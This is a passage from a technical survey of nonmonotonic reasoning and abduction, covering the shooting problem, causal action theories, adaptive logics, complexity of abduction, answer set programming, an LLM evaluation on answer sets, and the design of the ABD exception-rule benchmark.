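Lifschitz's *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)* (1987) and Haugh's *Simple Causal Minimizations for Temporal Persistence and Projection* (1987) also reply, by minimising causes instead of changes. The theory lists which actions cause which changes, and a fact cannot change without a cause. No axiom makes waiting a cause of unloading, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. This approach solves the murder mystery too, because if the gun had not been loaded, we would have to invent a new cause for Fred's death.

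According to Baker and Ginsberg, the difficulty is that we cannot list every causal connection, since some follow from others. Suppose we add that Fred is dead exactly when he is not alive. We would like to conclude that shooting, which causes him not to be alive, also causes him to be dead. But in another minimal set of causes, he dies when someone loads the gun, so the shot need not cause his death. Baker and Ginsberg found none of the proposed repairs completely satisfactory.

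In their own solution, an exception depends on which facts hold when an action takes place, not on how those facts came about. They also require every consistent combination of facts to occur in some possible situation, whether or not it is part of the story. So in some situation Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, and shooting him there ends his life. Every history must therefore include the exception "shooting ends life when Fred is alive and the gun is loaded". A gun that unloads itself during the wait would add a second exception, so the intended history is now the only minimal one. The user must supply a list of facts that describes each situation completely.

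Hudson Turner and Norman McCain, working with Lifschitz at the University of Texas, later developed an approach that does not compare histories. Turner (1998), in *Causal Action Theories and Satisfiability Planning*, traces the shooting problem to minimising change across all moments at once, which allows a change at one moment to be traded for a change at another. In his theories every fact in a history must have a cause, but a fact that persists counts as caused, so only changes need an explanation.

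McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, writes the shooting example as rules of the form "if this is true, then that is caused":

- If someone loads the gun at time t, it is caused to be loaded at t + 1.
- If someone shoots at t and the gun is loaded, the victim is caused to be dead at t + 1.
- If someone shoots at t, the gun is caused to be unloaded at t + 1.
- If a fact is true at t and at t + 1, it is caused to be true at t + 1, and likewise if it is false at both times.

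In the rival history, the gun is loaded before the wait and unloaded after it. The persistence rule applies only when the gun's state stays the same, and nobody shot during the wait, so no rule causes the gun to be unloaded. The history is therefore impossible, and we don't have to rank it against the intended one.

McCain's rules also allow any action to happen or not happen at any time. If we add theft to the actions, there is one possible history for each time someone could have stolen the missing car, and we can conclude only that the theft happened between parking and looking. This also makes prediction harder. If we add unloading the gun, someone may have unloaded it during the wait, so the man's death no longer follows unless we assume that nothing happened beyond what the story mentions.

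Ordinary "if … then" formulas cannot replace these rules. McCain's example is a switch that controls a light. In ordinary logic, "whenever the switch is closed, the light is on" implies that whenever the light is off, the switch is open. If we treat whatever follows from an action's effects as a further effect, we conclude that turning off the light opens the switch.

McCain's rules do not identify causes, however. Suppose one switch controls lights A and B. Whenever A is on, the switch is closed, so B is caused to be on. The rule "if A is on, then B is caused to be on" is therefore correct, but A being on does not explain why B is on. McCain regarded such rules as sufficient for prediction and planning, but not for abduction understood as finding the best causal explanation.

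### What to conclude from a tie

Sometimes we know nothing that favours one minimal explanation over another. In an example from Poole, Polly is big and feathered, and she runs. Such an animal is an emu by one default and an ostrich by another. No animal is both, so there are two extensions, one in which Polly is an emu and one in which she is an ostrich. She is a bird in both, since emus and ostriches are birds.

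Poole considers four responses:

- accept either conclusion;
- accept neither;
- accept that Polly is an emu or an ostrich;
- treat the tie as a mistake in the knowledge base.

The last response makes sense if defaults are conventions under which the user has promised to list every exception. Accepting either conclusion means predicting both that Polly is an emu and that she is not. Poole thinks this is closer to "may be true" than to a prediction.

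The remaining two responses are both cautious, but they allow different conclusions. Poole calls a set of defaults incontestable if no consistent set of defaults leads to its negation. Polly's emu and ostrich defaults are both contestable, because each implies the negation of the other. If we use only incontestable defaults, we can conclude nothing about Polly's kind, not even that she is a bird. If we accept whatever holds in every extension, as Poole prefers, we conclude that she is an emu or an ostrich, and therefore a bird.

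His preference is reasonable if one of the two defaults is right about Polly. But a rhea is also big and feathered, and it runs. If Polly is a rhea, both defaults fail and "emu or ostrich" is false. No extension allows for this, because an extension applies as many defaults as possible and one failure is enough to avoid the contradiction. Using only uncontested defaults avoids the error, but then we cannot conclude that Polly is a bird.

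Thielscher (1993), in *On prediction in Theorist*, found that the existing program for checking whether a conclusion holds in every extension gave wrong answers when users added constraints, which block certain combinations of defaults without adding any facts. For example, suppose Joe, a football fan, was born in New Orleans and lives in San Francisco. By default he supports the New Orleans Saints, and by default he supports the San Francisco 49ers. Supporting both would not be contradictory, but a constraint forbids using both defaults for one person, so each extension contains only one team. The program checked only for contradictions, so it predicted that Joe supports the Saints, although this holds in just one extension. Thielscher's corrected algorithm also checks for sets of defaults that the constraints do not allow together.

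The logician Diderik Batens built the choice between Poole's two cautious responses into his adaptive logics. An adaptive logic has a list of formulas that count as abnormalities, and it treats each of them as false unless the premises prevent this. We withdraw a line of a proof that depends on an abnormality being false if later lines cast doubt on that assumption.

Batens defined two main strategies for cases in which the premises entail that at least one of several abnormalities is true but not which. Under the reliability strategy, every abnormality in a minimal list of this kind is suspect, and we may assume that only the others are false. The minimal abnormality strategy, like circumscription, keeps only the situations whose set of abnormalities is subset-minimal. The strategies differ on these two premises, in which ∨ means "or":

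Ab₁ ∨ Ab₂

(¬Ab₁ → Q) ∧ (¬Ab₂ → Q)

| Abnormalities that are true | Is Q true? | Kept under minimal abnormality | Kept under reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| only Ab₁ | yes | yes | yes |
| only Ab₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| both | yes or no | no | yes |

Q follows under minimal abnormality but not under reliability. This is Poole's example if Q is "Polly is a bird" and each abnormality is the failure of one default. The situation in which both defaults fail is then the one where Polly might be a rhea.

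The minimal lists are the same as Reiter's minimal conflict sets, so we can apply both strategies to the faulty adder. Every gate except A1 is suspect, and under either strategy we conclude that A1 works. Under minimal abnormality, but not under the other strategy, we also conclude that X2 works if X1 is faulty.

Meheus and Batens published an adaptive logic for abduction in 2006. Its abnormalities are cases in which every A is B and some object is B but not A. Assuming that such cases do not occur lets us infer a cause from its effect, such as rain from wet grass. If rain and a sprinkler would each explain the wet grass, the logic lets us infer only that one or the other was responsible.

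### What the number of exceptions leaves out

Researchers had hoped that one general method of minimising would give the right conclusions in any domain. Hanks and McDermott concluded from the shooting problem that researchers instead had to work out which histories were right and then find an axiom that selected them, so the preference justified the axiom. Hanks and McDermott also point out that if several years had passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. Each history would still contain one exception, but our judgment would change because of what we know about guns left for years.

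Specificity also needs such knowledge. Poole's test works from the rules themselves, but it depends on which facts we call necessary, and the formulas don't determine that. If we treated "every penguin is a bird" as a contingent fact, the test would set it aside, and Penguin(Tweety) would no longer make her a bird. Only the penguin rule would then prove anything from Penguin(Tweety), so each rule would count as more general than the other, and the test would not settle whether Tweety flies.

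## How hard it is to find a minimal explanation

Even when we have decided what makes an explanation best, finding the best one may take too long. There are 64 ways to choose which of six birds to mark as abnormal, and we can try them all. For 60 birds there are more than 10¹⁸. Complexity theory studies whether any method can avoid most of this work, and sorts problems by how quickly the work grows with their size.

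### Rounds of guessing and checking

The results below are mostly about propositional theories, whose formulas combine whole statements, such as Weekend and Skiing, without variables. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. To show that a propositional theory is consistent, we can guess which statements are true and quickly check the guess against each formula. Problems whose yes answers can be checked this way form the class NP. Entailment holds when there is no counterexample, so we can guess and check a no answer instead, and problems of this kind form the class coNP. The polynomial hierarchy extends these classes by letting an opponent reply to our guess. A problem is in Σ₂ if the answer is yes exactly when we can make a guess that passes a quick check whatever the opponent replies. In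 Σ₃ we guess again after the reply, in Σ₄ the opponent replies again, and so on. In the corresponding Π classes, the opponent moves first. NP is Σ₁, and coNP is Π₁.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and we can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it, so complete problems are the hardest in their class. Most computer scientists believe that each extra round makes the hardest problems harder.

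### Classical theories and default theories

Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob classified the complexity of abduction from classical propositional theories in 1995. They considered entailment-based explanations whose assumptions come from a given set of hypotheses. With Nicola Leone, they then classified abduction from Reiter's default theories, for both credulous and skeptical explanations. In the table, "minimal" means subset-minimal, and each problem is complete for the class shown. Where the table lists two classes, solving the problem means answering one question from each class.

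| Question | Classical theory | Default theory, credulous | Default theory, skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set an explanation? | Σ₁ and Π₁ | Σ₂ | Σ₂ and Π₂ |
| Is this set a minimal explanation? | Σ₁ and Π₁ | Σ₂ and Π₂ | Π₃ |
| Does an explanation exist? | Σ₂ | Σ₂ | Σ₃ |
| Is this assumption in some explanation? | Σ₂ | Σ₂ | Σ₃ |
| Is this assumption in some minimal explanation? | Σ₂ | Σ₃ | Σ₄ |

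In the classical column, asking for a minimal explanation does not change the complexity class, because classical entailment is monotonic. If dropping one assumption breaks an explanation, dropping more cannot repair it. To check that an explanation with 20 assumptions is minimal, we therefore need to test only the 20 sets that leave out one assumption, rather than all 1,048,575 proper subsets.

Other ways of comparing explanations can take more computation. We can find the smallest number of assumptions needed by repeatedly halving the range of possible answers, which takes five Σ₂ questions for 20 hypotheses. Eiter and Gottlob found that giving some hypotheses priority over others can raise the complexity to the third level of the polynomial hierarchy.

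In default logic, dropping one assumption at a time is not enough. Suppose a hallway light has two switches. By default it is on if we can consistently assume that nobody has flipped either switch, and it is certainly on if someone has flipped both:

: ¬Flipped₁ ∧ ¬Flipped₂ / On

Flipped₁ ∧ Flipped₂ → On

We see that the light is on, and we may assume that someone flipped either switch, or both. Assuming both flips entails that the light is on. If we drop either assumption, the remaining flip blocks the default, and nothing else entails that the light is on. The pair therefore passes the test of dropping one assumption at a time, but it is not minimal, because with no assumptions at all the default applies and the light is on. The same happened with the two inverters that pass their input through. To be sure that a set is minimal, we may have to check all its subsets.

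Abduction from default theories has four sources of difficulty: the many sets of hypotheses we could assume, the test for minimality, the many extensions a default theory can have, and ordinary logical reasoning. The hardest question in the table involves all four, and each adds a round. To show that an assumption belongs to some minimal skeptical explanation:

1. We guess an explanation that contains the assumption.
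2. We must show that every smaller set fails to explain the observation.
3. To show that a smaller set fails, we can guess an extension that does not contain the observation.
4. To confirm that this guess is an extension, we need entailment, which involves every possible situation.

Guesses and replies therefore alternate over four rounds, which puts the problem in Σ₄. A smaller set can also fail by leaving the theory without a consistent extension, but checking for this does not add a round.

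For credulous explanations, some of these rounds merge. We can guess the explanation and an extension that contains the observation in one round, since consecutive guesses count as one. A smaller set fails to explain the observation only if none of its extensions contains it, so checking every smaller set and all its extensions also takes one round. That leaves three rounds if the explanation must be minimal and two if it need not be.

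### Easier cases

Restricting the formulas allowed in a default theory lets us see two of the four sources of difficulty separately. Thomas and Vollmer's *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* surveys such results for the simpler task of deciding whether a statement holds in at least one extension, with no hypotheses to choose.

| Connectives allowed in formulas | Number of extensions | Complexity |
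|---|---|---|
| all | from none to 2ⁿ for n defaults | Σ₂ |
| only ¬ | possibly exponentially many | NP |
| only ∧ and ∨ | exactly one | coNP |
| only ∧ | exactly one | P |

With only negation, each formula is a single statement or its denial, so deduction is trivial and the only difficulty is choosing among extensions. With only "and" and "or", there is no choice of extension, and all the difficulty is in deduction. The fragments in the last two rows can't be used to reason about exceptions, because formulas without negation never contradict one another. No default's justification ever fails, so every default applies once its prerequisite is derived.

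Abduction from classical theories is easy when all the rules have the form "if a and b, then c" and no rule makes anything impossible, because adding assumptions can then never cause a contradiction. We assume every hypothesis and check whether the observation follows. If it does, we go through the hypotheses one at a time and drop each one whose removal still lets the observation follow. The remaining hypotheses form a subset-minimal explanation.

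The problem becomes hard if we also allow rules of the form "a and b cannot both be true". Suppose we want to know whether a set of conditions such as "p or q" and "not p or r" can all be true together. For each letter we create two hypotheses, that it is true and that it is false, and forbid assuming both. We then add rules such as "if p is true, the first condition is met", and take as our observation that all the conditions are met. An explanation exists exactly when the conditions can all be true together. Bart Selman and Hector Levesque reached the corresponding result in *Abductive and Default Reasoning* (1990). They showed that some explanations are quick to generate, but that producing one that uses only a given set of assumptions is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Deciding whether any explanation contains a given hypothesis is also NP-hard. They found that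 generating explanations and generating extensions in Reiter's logic share the same core subtask.

There are few levels of difficulty between these cases. According to *A Fine-Grained Complexity View on Propositional Abduction* (2025), deciding whether an explanation exists is in P, NP-complete, coNP-complete or Σ₂-complete, depending on which types of constraint the theory may contain. The paper then examines which of the hard types allow algorithms faster than exhaustive search.

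### How solvers minimise abnormality

Rules about birds contain variables, so before using a propositional solver we have to ground them, which means writing out one copy for each object. This works if we assume that the named objects are the only ones and that different names refer to different objects. The bird rule then becomes six formulas:

Bird(a) ∧ ¬Ab(a) → Flies(a)

and so on up to f. One rule with three variables has a million copies when there are 100 objects. Eiter and colleagues made the same two assumptions for default theories with variables, and found that abduction is then decidable but exponentially more complex than in the propositional case.

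After grounding, the next step is to find an explanation that marks as few objects as possible. This is simpler for consistency-based explanations than for the entailment-based tasks in the table. If the theory describes only normal behaviour, we can start with every object marked and unmark them one at a time, putting a mark back whenever removing it causes a conflict. For the six birds, this takes six calls to a solver and gives {e, f}.

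For the faulty adder, the same method can miss the smallest diagnosis. Unmarking the gates in the order X1, X2, A1, A2, O1 removes X1, A1 and A2 and leaves {X2, O1}. This diagnosis is minimal, but {X1} is also a diagnosis and has one gate fewer. To find the fewest exceptions, we can limit the number of Ab atoms (ground statements such as Ab(e)) and raise the limit from 0 until a solution appears. For the adder, a solution first appears at a limit of 1. Unlike unmarking, this method also works when the theory describes faults.

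Conflict sets can reduce the number of limits we need to try. For the birds, {e} and {f} are conflict sets with no member in common, so any explanation must mark at least two birds. Marking e and f is enough, so two is the minimum, and we don't need to try any other set.

Programmers often write such problems in answer set programming, a language whose rules can include "not", meaning that a statement does not follow. The bird rule becomes "x flies if x is a bird and not Ab(x)". An answer set is a set of statements that the program's rules support, much like one of Reiter's extensions. To test a candidate S:

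1. We delete every rule that contains "not p" for some p in S.
2. We delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules.
3. S is an answer set if it satisfies the rules that are left and no smaller set contained in S does.

If the only fact is Bird(Tweety), the candidate {Bird(Tweety), Flies(Tweety)} passes. It does not contain Ab(Tweety), so the second step leaves the rule "Tweety flies if Tweety is a bird", and the candidate is the smallest set that satisfies this rule and the fact. The candidate {Bird(Tweety)} fails because it breaks the rule.

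For abduction, we let the solver choose which Ab atoms to add, require the program to agree with the observations, and ask for the answer set with the fewest Ab atoms. *Abductive Logic Programs with Penalization* (Perri, Scarcello and Leone, 2003) studies a more general version in which each hypothesis can have its own penalty. Tompits (2003) translates abduction from default theories into a quantified Boolean formula, a propositional formula that can also state that something holds for some or for every choice of truth values. The translation takes polynomial time, and a general solver finds the formula's solutions, which are the explanations.

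Complexity classes describe the worst case, and practical problems are often easier. According to *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*, modern solvers can often handle the Σ₂ questions for classical theories, such as whether an explanation exists or includes a given assumption. Counting or listing all the explanations takes far more computation. As a compromise, the paper proposes looking for assumptions that belong to some explanations but not all.

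### Checking a proposed explanation

Checking one proposed exception rule is easy when the world is small and finite and we know all its facts. To check the rule "every bird that swims is abnormal" in a world with six birds, we only have to test each bird. A rule whose condition uses ∀ or ∃ takes longer to check, because we must try every object for each quantifier. With 10 objects and two nested quantifiers, we test each object against 100 pairs, which makes about 1,000 combinations.

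Finding the best formula is much harder, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. But the author of a reasoning test doesn't need to find it. A solver can calculate the smallest possible number of exceptions in advance, and a program can check each answer exactly and compare its number of exceptions with that minimum. ABD, a benchmark of exception rules for language models, uses a program to check answers this way.

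Even the checking can be difficult for language models. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, tested 14 models from 2025 or earlier on two tasks with answer set programs. The models had to decide whether a candidate was an answer set in one task and compute an answer set in the other. Each task had 1,000 generated problems, averaging about 15 rules, 14 starting facts and 22 facts per answer set. They also adapted 47 classic programs, including Sudoku and job scheduling.

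| Problems | Checking a candidate (F1 score) | Computing an answer set (exactly correct) |
|---|---|---|
| generated | 64.7% | 23.2% |
| classic programs | 57.6% | 8.6% |

The two scores are not directly comparable, because guessing does much better on checking than on computing answer sets. The F1 score for checking averages a model's accuracy on correct and incorrect candidates, and random guessing gets about 50%. A guess has almost no chance of matching a whole answer set. When the problems were in symbols, seven of the eight models not built for extended reasoning scored between 41% and 55% on checking, about as well as random guessing. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had only a small gap, scoring 87% on checking and computing 82% of the answer sets correctly.

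When the same programs were written in English, DeepSeek-R1 computed only 30% of the answer sets correctly. Ren and colleagues think scoring may explain some of the difference between the two formats across the models, because answers in English are harder to match to the reference answer. On the classic programs, the best model, o3-mini, computed 26% correctly.

The models' checking errors came mostly from judging whether a set was complete. Ren and colleagues made each incorrect candidate by negating one fact in a correct answer set, removing one, or adding an altered copy of one. The models misjudged 39% of the candidates with a missing fact and 41% of the correct ones, and did better on the other changes. A negated fact can contradict a rule directly, but noticing a missing fact requires finding a rule that applies and whose conclusion is absent. A program can do this reliably by going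 through every rule. A test that used a language model to check the answers would add the checker's errors to those of the model being tested.

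## Exception rules that must repair several worlds at once

When we chose {e, f}, we decided which of the six birds are abnormal, but not whether a seventh bird would be. To decide that, we need an exception rule, a formula α(x) that is true of exactly the objects we treat as abnormal. We can apply the same formula to any world described with the same predicates, even if its objects are different.

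### From a list to a rule

Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, describe FOLD, a program that learns a default and its exceptions from examples. In their running example, Tweety and Et are birds that fly, Polly is a penguin that does not, and Kitty is a cat that does not. FOLD looks for a condition that separates the fliers from the others as well as possible, and chooses "is a bird". Polly still meets this condition, and no further one improves the separation. FOLD therefore swaps the two groups and looks for a rule that describes the exceptions. The result is a default with its own exception rule:

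- x flies if x is a bird and x is not abnormal.
- x is abnormal if x is a penguin.

Given the same examples, FOIL, the earlier program that FOLD extends, learns that anything flies if it is neither a cat nor a penguin. This rule fits all four cases but does not mention birds.

Sometimes the cases have nothing in common. Shakerin and colleagues add a jet that flies to their examples and give no other facts about it. FOLD finds no pattern, so it adds a rule that applies only to members of a list containing that jet. The rule fits the examples but can't be used to predict whether a second jet flies.

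### Validity, cost and gap

*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) describes a benchmark in which each problem gives a default and several small worlds, and the solver must find one exception rule that works in all of them. The rule cannot name objects, so it cannot simply list the exceptions. Unlike FOLD, the solver is given the default and receives no labeled exceptions.

A world in ABD has 9 to 12 objects. There are two properties, P and Q, and two relations between objects, R and S. The letters have no meaning, so knowledge about birds or circuits does not help. If R(x, y) is true, y is an R-successor of x.

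Let Θ be the theory, and let Θ[Ab := α] be the same theory with α in place of Ab. The definitions for a world W are:

- α is valid in W if Θ[Ab := α] is consistent with the facts of W.
- cost(α, W) = the number of objects in W of which α is true.
- OptCost(W) = the size of the smallest set A of objects for which Θ[Ab := A] is consistent with the facts of W.

The gap of a rule compares its total cost with the smallest possible total:

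Gap(α) = sum of cost(α, W) over all worlds − sum of OptCost(W) over all worlds

A rule solves a problem only if it is valid in every world, and only valid rules have a gap. The instructions tell the solver to prefer the valid rule with the lowest cost, and then the one with the smallest formula.

Every theory in ABD consists of one default:

∀x (Condition(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Conclusion(x))

An object is covered if it meets the default's condition, and it is a violator if it is covered but lacks the conclusion. When we know all the facts, the definitions reduce to counting. Only an unmarked violator can contradict the default, so a rule is valid exactly when it marks every violator. OptCost is the number of violators, and the gap is the number of marked objects that are not violators. Marking too many objects never makes a rule invalid, for the same reason that adding faults to the adder kept an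 explanation valid.

Among the six birds, e and f are the violators. Suppose d is a duck. The table compares four exception rules. Formula size is the number of connectives, predicates and variables in a formula.

| Exception rule | Formula size | Birds marked | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird(x) | 2 | all six | 6 | 4 |
| Swims(x) | 2 | d, e, f | 3 | 1 |
| Swims(x) ∧ ¬Duck(x) | 6 | e, f | 2 | 0 |
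| Bird(x) ∧ ¬Flies(x) | 6 | e, f | 2 | 0 |

In a new world, a sparrow flies, a penguin swims but does not fly, and an ostrich does neither. Swims(x) and Swims(x) ∧ ¬Duck(x) both mark only the penguin as abnormal. The default then entails that the ostrich flies, so both rules are invalid. If a gull that swims and flies replaces the ostrich, both rules are valid, but each marks the gull unnecessarily and has a gap of 1. The longer rule was perfect in the original world only because the one swimming bird that could fly there was a duck.

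We could repair the rule by adding "or x is an ostrich", then another clause for each new world where the rule fails. The formula would keep growing, and we would be back to something close to a list.

### Why the rule may not use every predicate

The last rule in the table, Bird(x) ∧ ¬Flies(x), has a general form:

α(x) = Condition(x) ∧ ¬Conclusion(x)

This formula is true of exactly the violators, so it is valid with a gap of zero in any world and for any default. If it were allowed, it would solve every problem in ABD without explaining anything. It would count a bird as an exception because the bird does not fly, which is the observation we wanted to explain. The problem is therefore trivial unless the exception rule is barred from using the predicates that state the observation.

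For this reason, Batzoglou bans some predicates from the answer to each problem. The table gives the seven defaults in words because the paper's main table and sample prompts number them differently. Under each default, an object that meets the condition should also satisfy the conclusion unless it is abnormal.

| Condition | Conclusion | The rule may use | The rule may not use |
|---|---|---|---|
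| x has an R-successor that is P | x is Q | P, R, S | Q |
| x has an R-successor that is P | x has an S-successor that is Q | P, R | Q, S |
| x has an S-successor that is P | x has an R-successor that is Q | P, S | Q, R |
| x has an R-successor that is P | x has an S-successor whose own R-successors are all P | P, Q, R | S |
| x has an R-successor that is P | all S-successors of x are Q | P, R, S | Q |
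| x is P | x has an R-successor | P, Q, S | R |
| x is P | all R-successors of x are Q | P, R, S | Q |

In three rows, the ban covers only some of the predicates in the conclusion. In the fourth row, for example, the conclusion uses S, R and P, and only S is banned. Banning S is still enough to prevent any allowed rule from marking exactly the violators in every world. Two worlds can have the same P, Q and R facts but different S facts, and an allowed rule then marks the same objects in both, although the violators may differ.

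By the same reasoning, a rule for the default in the second row can be valid in every possible world only if it marks every covered object, which amounts to giving up the default. If we start from any world and make every S fact false, the allowed facts do not change, so the rule marks the same objects as before. But every covered object is now a violator, so the rule must mark them all.

A default's condition can serve as its exception rule. The condition uses only allowed predicates in all seven rows, and the rule is valid in every world because a default no longer applies to anything once everything it covers is abnormal. So every problem in ABD has a short valid answer that anyone can copy from the theory.

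For the fifth and seventh defaults, a rule that marks slightly fewer objects as abnormal is also valid in every world. An object with no S-successors trivially satisfies "all its S-successors are Q", so the rule for the fifth default needs to mark only the covered objects that have an S-successor. The same holds for the seventh default, with R in place of S.

Any rule that costs less must rely on a connection between the allowed predicates and the banned ones that holds in the given worlds but does not follow from logic. Such rules can be quite simple. In one problem with the first default, the rule

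P(x) ∧ ∃y R(x, y) ∧ ∀z (R(x, z) → P(z))

marks five objects over five worlds, which is the smallest possible number, and it does not mention Q. It is also valid in the five worlds that the solver did not see.

### A sample problem

One of Batzoglou's sample problems uses the second default, under which an object with an R-successor that is P normally has an S-successor that is Q. The rule may use only P and R. We can work out the violators by hand for the last four of the six worlds. Besides the condition itself, the table tries two candidate rules:

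- Chain rule: x has an R-successor that is P, and that successor also has an R-successor that is P.
- Single rule: x has exactly one R-successor that is P.

| World | Covered objects | Violators | Marked by the chain rule | Marked by the single rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| third | a0, a5, a6, a7 | a0, a5 | a0, a5, a6, a7 | a0, a5, a6, a7 |
| fourth | a0, a3, a5 | a0 | a0, a3 | a0, a3, a5 |
| fifth | a3, a4 | a3 | a3 | a3, a4 |
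| sixth | a1, a3, a5, a7, a8, a9 | a5, a7 | a1, a3, a5, a7, a8, a9 | a1, a3, a7, a9 |
| Total | 15 | 6 | 13 | invalid |

The names do not carry over between worlds, so a0 in the third world is unrelated to a0 in the fourth.

Marking every covered object takes 15 marks, 9 more than the minimum. The chain rule is valid in these four worlds and saves two marks. In the fifth world it picks out exactly the one violator, and in the third and sixth it is no better than the condition. The single rule is valid in three worlds but fails in the sixth, where a5 has two R-successors that are P. From the first three rows alone, we would have had no reason to reject it.

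### Objects that a rule cannot tell apart

OptCost allows a different set of objects in each world and does not require one formula to define all these sets, so it may be lower than the cost of any allowed rule. Suppose that the vocabulary for the six birds contains only Bird and Swims. Then d, e and f are all birds that swim, and no formula can distinguish them. Any formula that is true of e is also true of d, so a valid rule must mark at least three birds, and its gap is at least 1. Adding Duck to the vocabulary removes this obstacle.

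When the worlds are finite and all facts are known, some formula marks exactly the violators if and only if no fact-preserving pairing matches a violator with a non-violator. Such a pairing matches the objects of one world one-to-one with those of another, or of the same world, so that all the allowed facts agree. Every formula is true of both paired objects or of neither, so no formula can separate a violator from a non-violator paired with it. If no violator is paired with a non-violator, a formula can mark the violators by describing the entire pattern of allowed facts in each world and each violator's place in it. For a world of ten objects in which the rule may use P and R, there are 110 such facts, so a full description would have more than 300 nodes.

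Small random worlds rarely have such pairings, so a zero-gap rule usually exists, though it may be enormous. Batzoglou acknowledges that on small worlds a large case-by-case formula can often match the lower bound. A small gap is therefore good evidence only if the formula is also short or works in worlds the solver has not seen.

In *Separating Positive and Negative Data Examples by Concepts and Formulas*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2020) study when a formula in a restricted vocabulary can separate two groups of examples. The vocabulary may be restricted, for example, to keep features such as gender and skin colour out of the formula. Their setting also has background rules, and the data may be incomplete. In one example, every A has an R-successor that is B and another that is not B. We know that a is an A and that b has c as an R-successor. The formula "x has two different R-successors"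 uses only R and separates a from b, because it follows for a and not for b. Banning A and B from the formula therefore does not prevent the separation, because the rule about them has consequences that can be expressed using only R.

Restricting the vocabulary can make it much harder to decide whether a separating formula exists. For the guarded fragment, a part of first-order logic that limits how formulas may use quantifiers, an algorithm can always decide this if the whole vocabulary is available. Jung and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do so in general once the vocabulary is restricted. Their proof concerns a formula that must follow for the positive examples and need not follow for the negative ones. ABD avoids this difficulty by using finite worlds, in which we could try every pairing.

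The companion benchmark *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) labels some objects in each world and asks for a formula that is true of exactly those objects. An exact answer always exists because the labels come from a hidden formula in the same vocabulary. In ABD, the violators depend on banned facts, so there may be no rule that marks exactly the violators. Marking an extra object makes an answer wrong in INDUCTION, but in ABD it only adds to the cost.

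### When some facts are unknown

In two of ABD's three settings, some R and S facts are missing from each world, while P and Q are always complete. A completion fills in every missing fact as true or false. We write W^C for the world W after completion C. Under the "partial" setting, a rule has to work for some completion, and its cost is the best case:

- α is valid in W if it is valid in W^C for at least one C.
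- cost(α, W) = the smallest number of objects that α marks in any W^C in which it is valid.
- OptCost(W) = the smallest OptCost(W^C) over all C.

Under the "skeptical" setting, a rule has to work for every completion, and its cost is the worst case:

- α is valid in W if it is valid in W^C for every C.
- cost(α, W) = the largest number of objects that α marks in any W^C.
- OptCost(W) = the largest OptCost(W^C) over all C.

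In both settings, we choose completions separately for each world. The two conditions resemble credulous and skeptical explanation, with completions in place of extensions.

We can apply both to the rule Swims(x) and the original six birds, hiding one fact at a time.

| Unknown fact | Some completion | Every completion |
|---|---|---|
| whether c swims | valid, cost 3, gap 1 | valid, cost 4, gap 2 |
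| whether d swims | valid, cost 2, gap 0 | valid, cost 3, gap 1 |
| whether f swims | valid, cost 3, gap 1 | invalid |

Bird c flies, so marking it is harmless but unnecessary, and the cost is 3 or 4 depending on whether it swims. If we do not know whether d swims, the partial setting lets us assume that it does not, and the rule then marks exactly the two violators. The same rule therefore scores better when we don't know whether d swims. If we do not know whether f swims, the rule works only if f swims. In the completion where f does not swim, the rule marks only two birds, but we cannot count this as a cost of 2, because the default then wrongly entails that f flies.

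Missing facts can also concern the default's conclusion. If we did not know whether a flies, in the partial setting we could assume that it does, and Swims(x) would still be valid. In the skeptical setting, Swims(x) would not be valid, because a might be a violator and Swims(x) does not mark it. The smallest possible cost would rise from 2 to 3.

We can calculate each lower bound from a single completion, because in all seven defaults, making a given missing fact true can only add violators or only remove them. In the second default, making an unknown R fact true may bring another object under the default but never releases one, and making an unknown S fact false may remove an object's conclusion but never supplies one. Any object that is a violator in some completion is therefore also a violator in the completion where every unknown R fact is true and every unknown S fact is false. The skeptical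 lower bound is the number of violators in this worst completion, and the partial lower bound is the number in the opposite one, where every unknown R fact is false and every unknown S fact is true.

This also settles a discrepancy in Batzoglou's paper, which defines the skeptical lower bound in two ways. In the main text, it is the largest OptCost over all completions, as above. In an appendix, it is the size of the smallest single set of objects that works for every completion. The two can differ. If an unknown fact made g a violator when true and h a violator when false, each completion would have one violator, but a single set that works for both would have to contain g and h. For the seven defaults in ABD, one completion contains all the possible violators, so the two definitions give the same number.

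Checking a proposed rule still takes a search, because making more of the missing facts true can cause the rule to mark more objects or fewer. For example, a rule that marks objects without R-successors marks fewer of them as more R facts become true. In a sample problem for the partial setting, each world leaves 15 facts unknown and so has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 completions. ABD uses the solver Z3 for this search. In the partial setting, Z3 looks for a completion that satisfies the default. In the skeptical setting, it looks for one that violates the default, and the rule is valid if there is none.

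The rule that marks every covered object is valid in both settings, since it is valid in each completion separately.

### How the problems are built

ABD has 600 problems. The sixth and seventh defaults in the table appear only in the skeptical setting, and the others appear in all three settings.

| | All facts known | Some completion | Every completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 195 | 243 | 162 |
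| Worlds shown to the solver, on average | 9.0 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Objects per world | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 | 10 to 12 |
| Smallest possible cost per world, on average | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| Cost of the planted rule per world, on average | 1.78 | 1.68 | 2.05 |

The last row refers to the rule from which the generator starts. If someone drew all the facts at random, the allowed predicates would have no connection with the banned ones, and there would be nothing for a solver to find. The generator therefore picks a rule from a library of templates, using only allowed predicates, and keeps only worlds that suit it:

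1. The planted rule must be valid in the world.
2. The world must have at least one violator, but violators may make up at most a fifth of its objects. This allows one violator in a world of nine objects, and two in a world of ten to twelve.
3. The planted rule may mark at most one object more than necessary.

These conditions create the connection that a good answer can use. The planted rule is never the only correct answer. On average it marks about half an object more per world than the lower bound, and a solver may find a rule that marks fewer objects.

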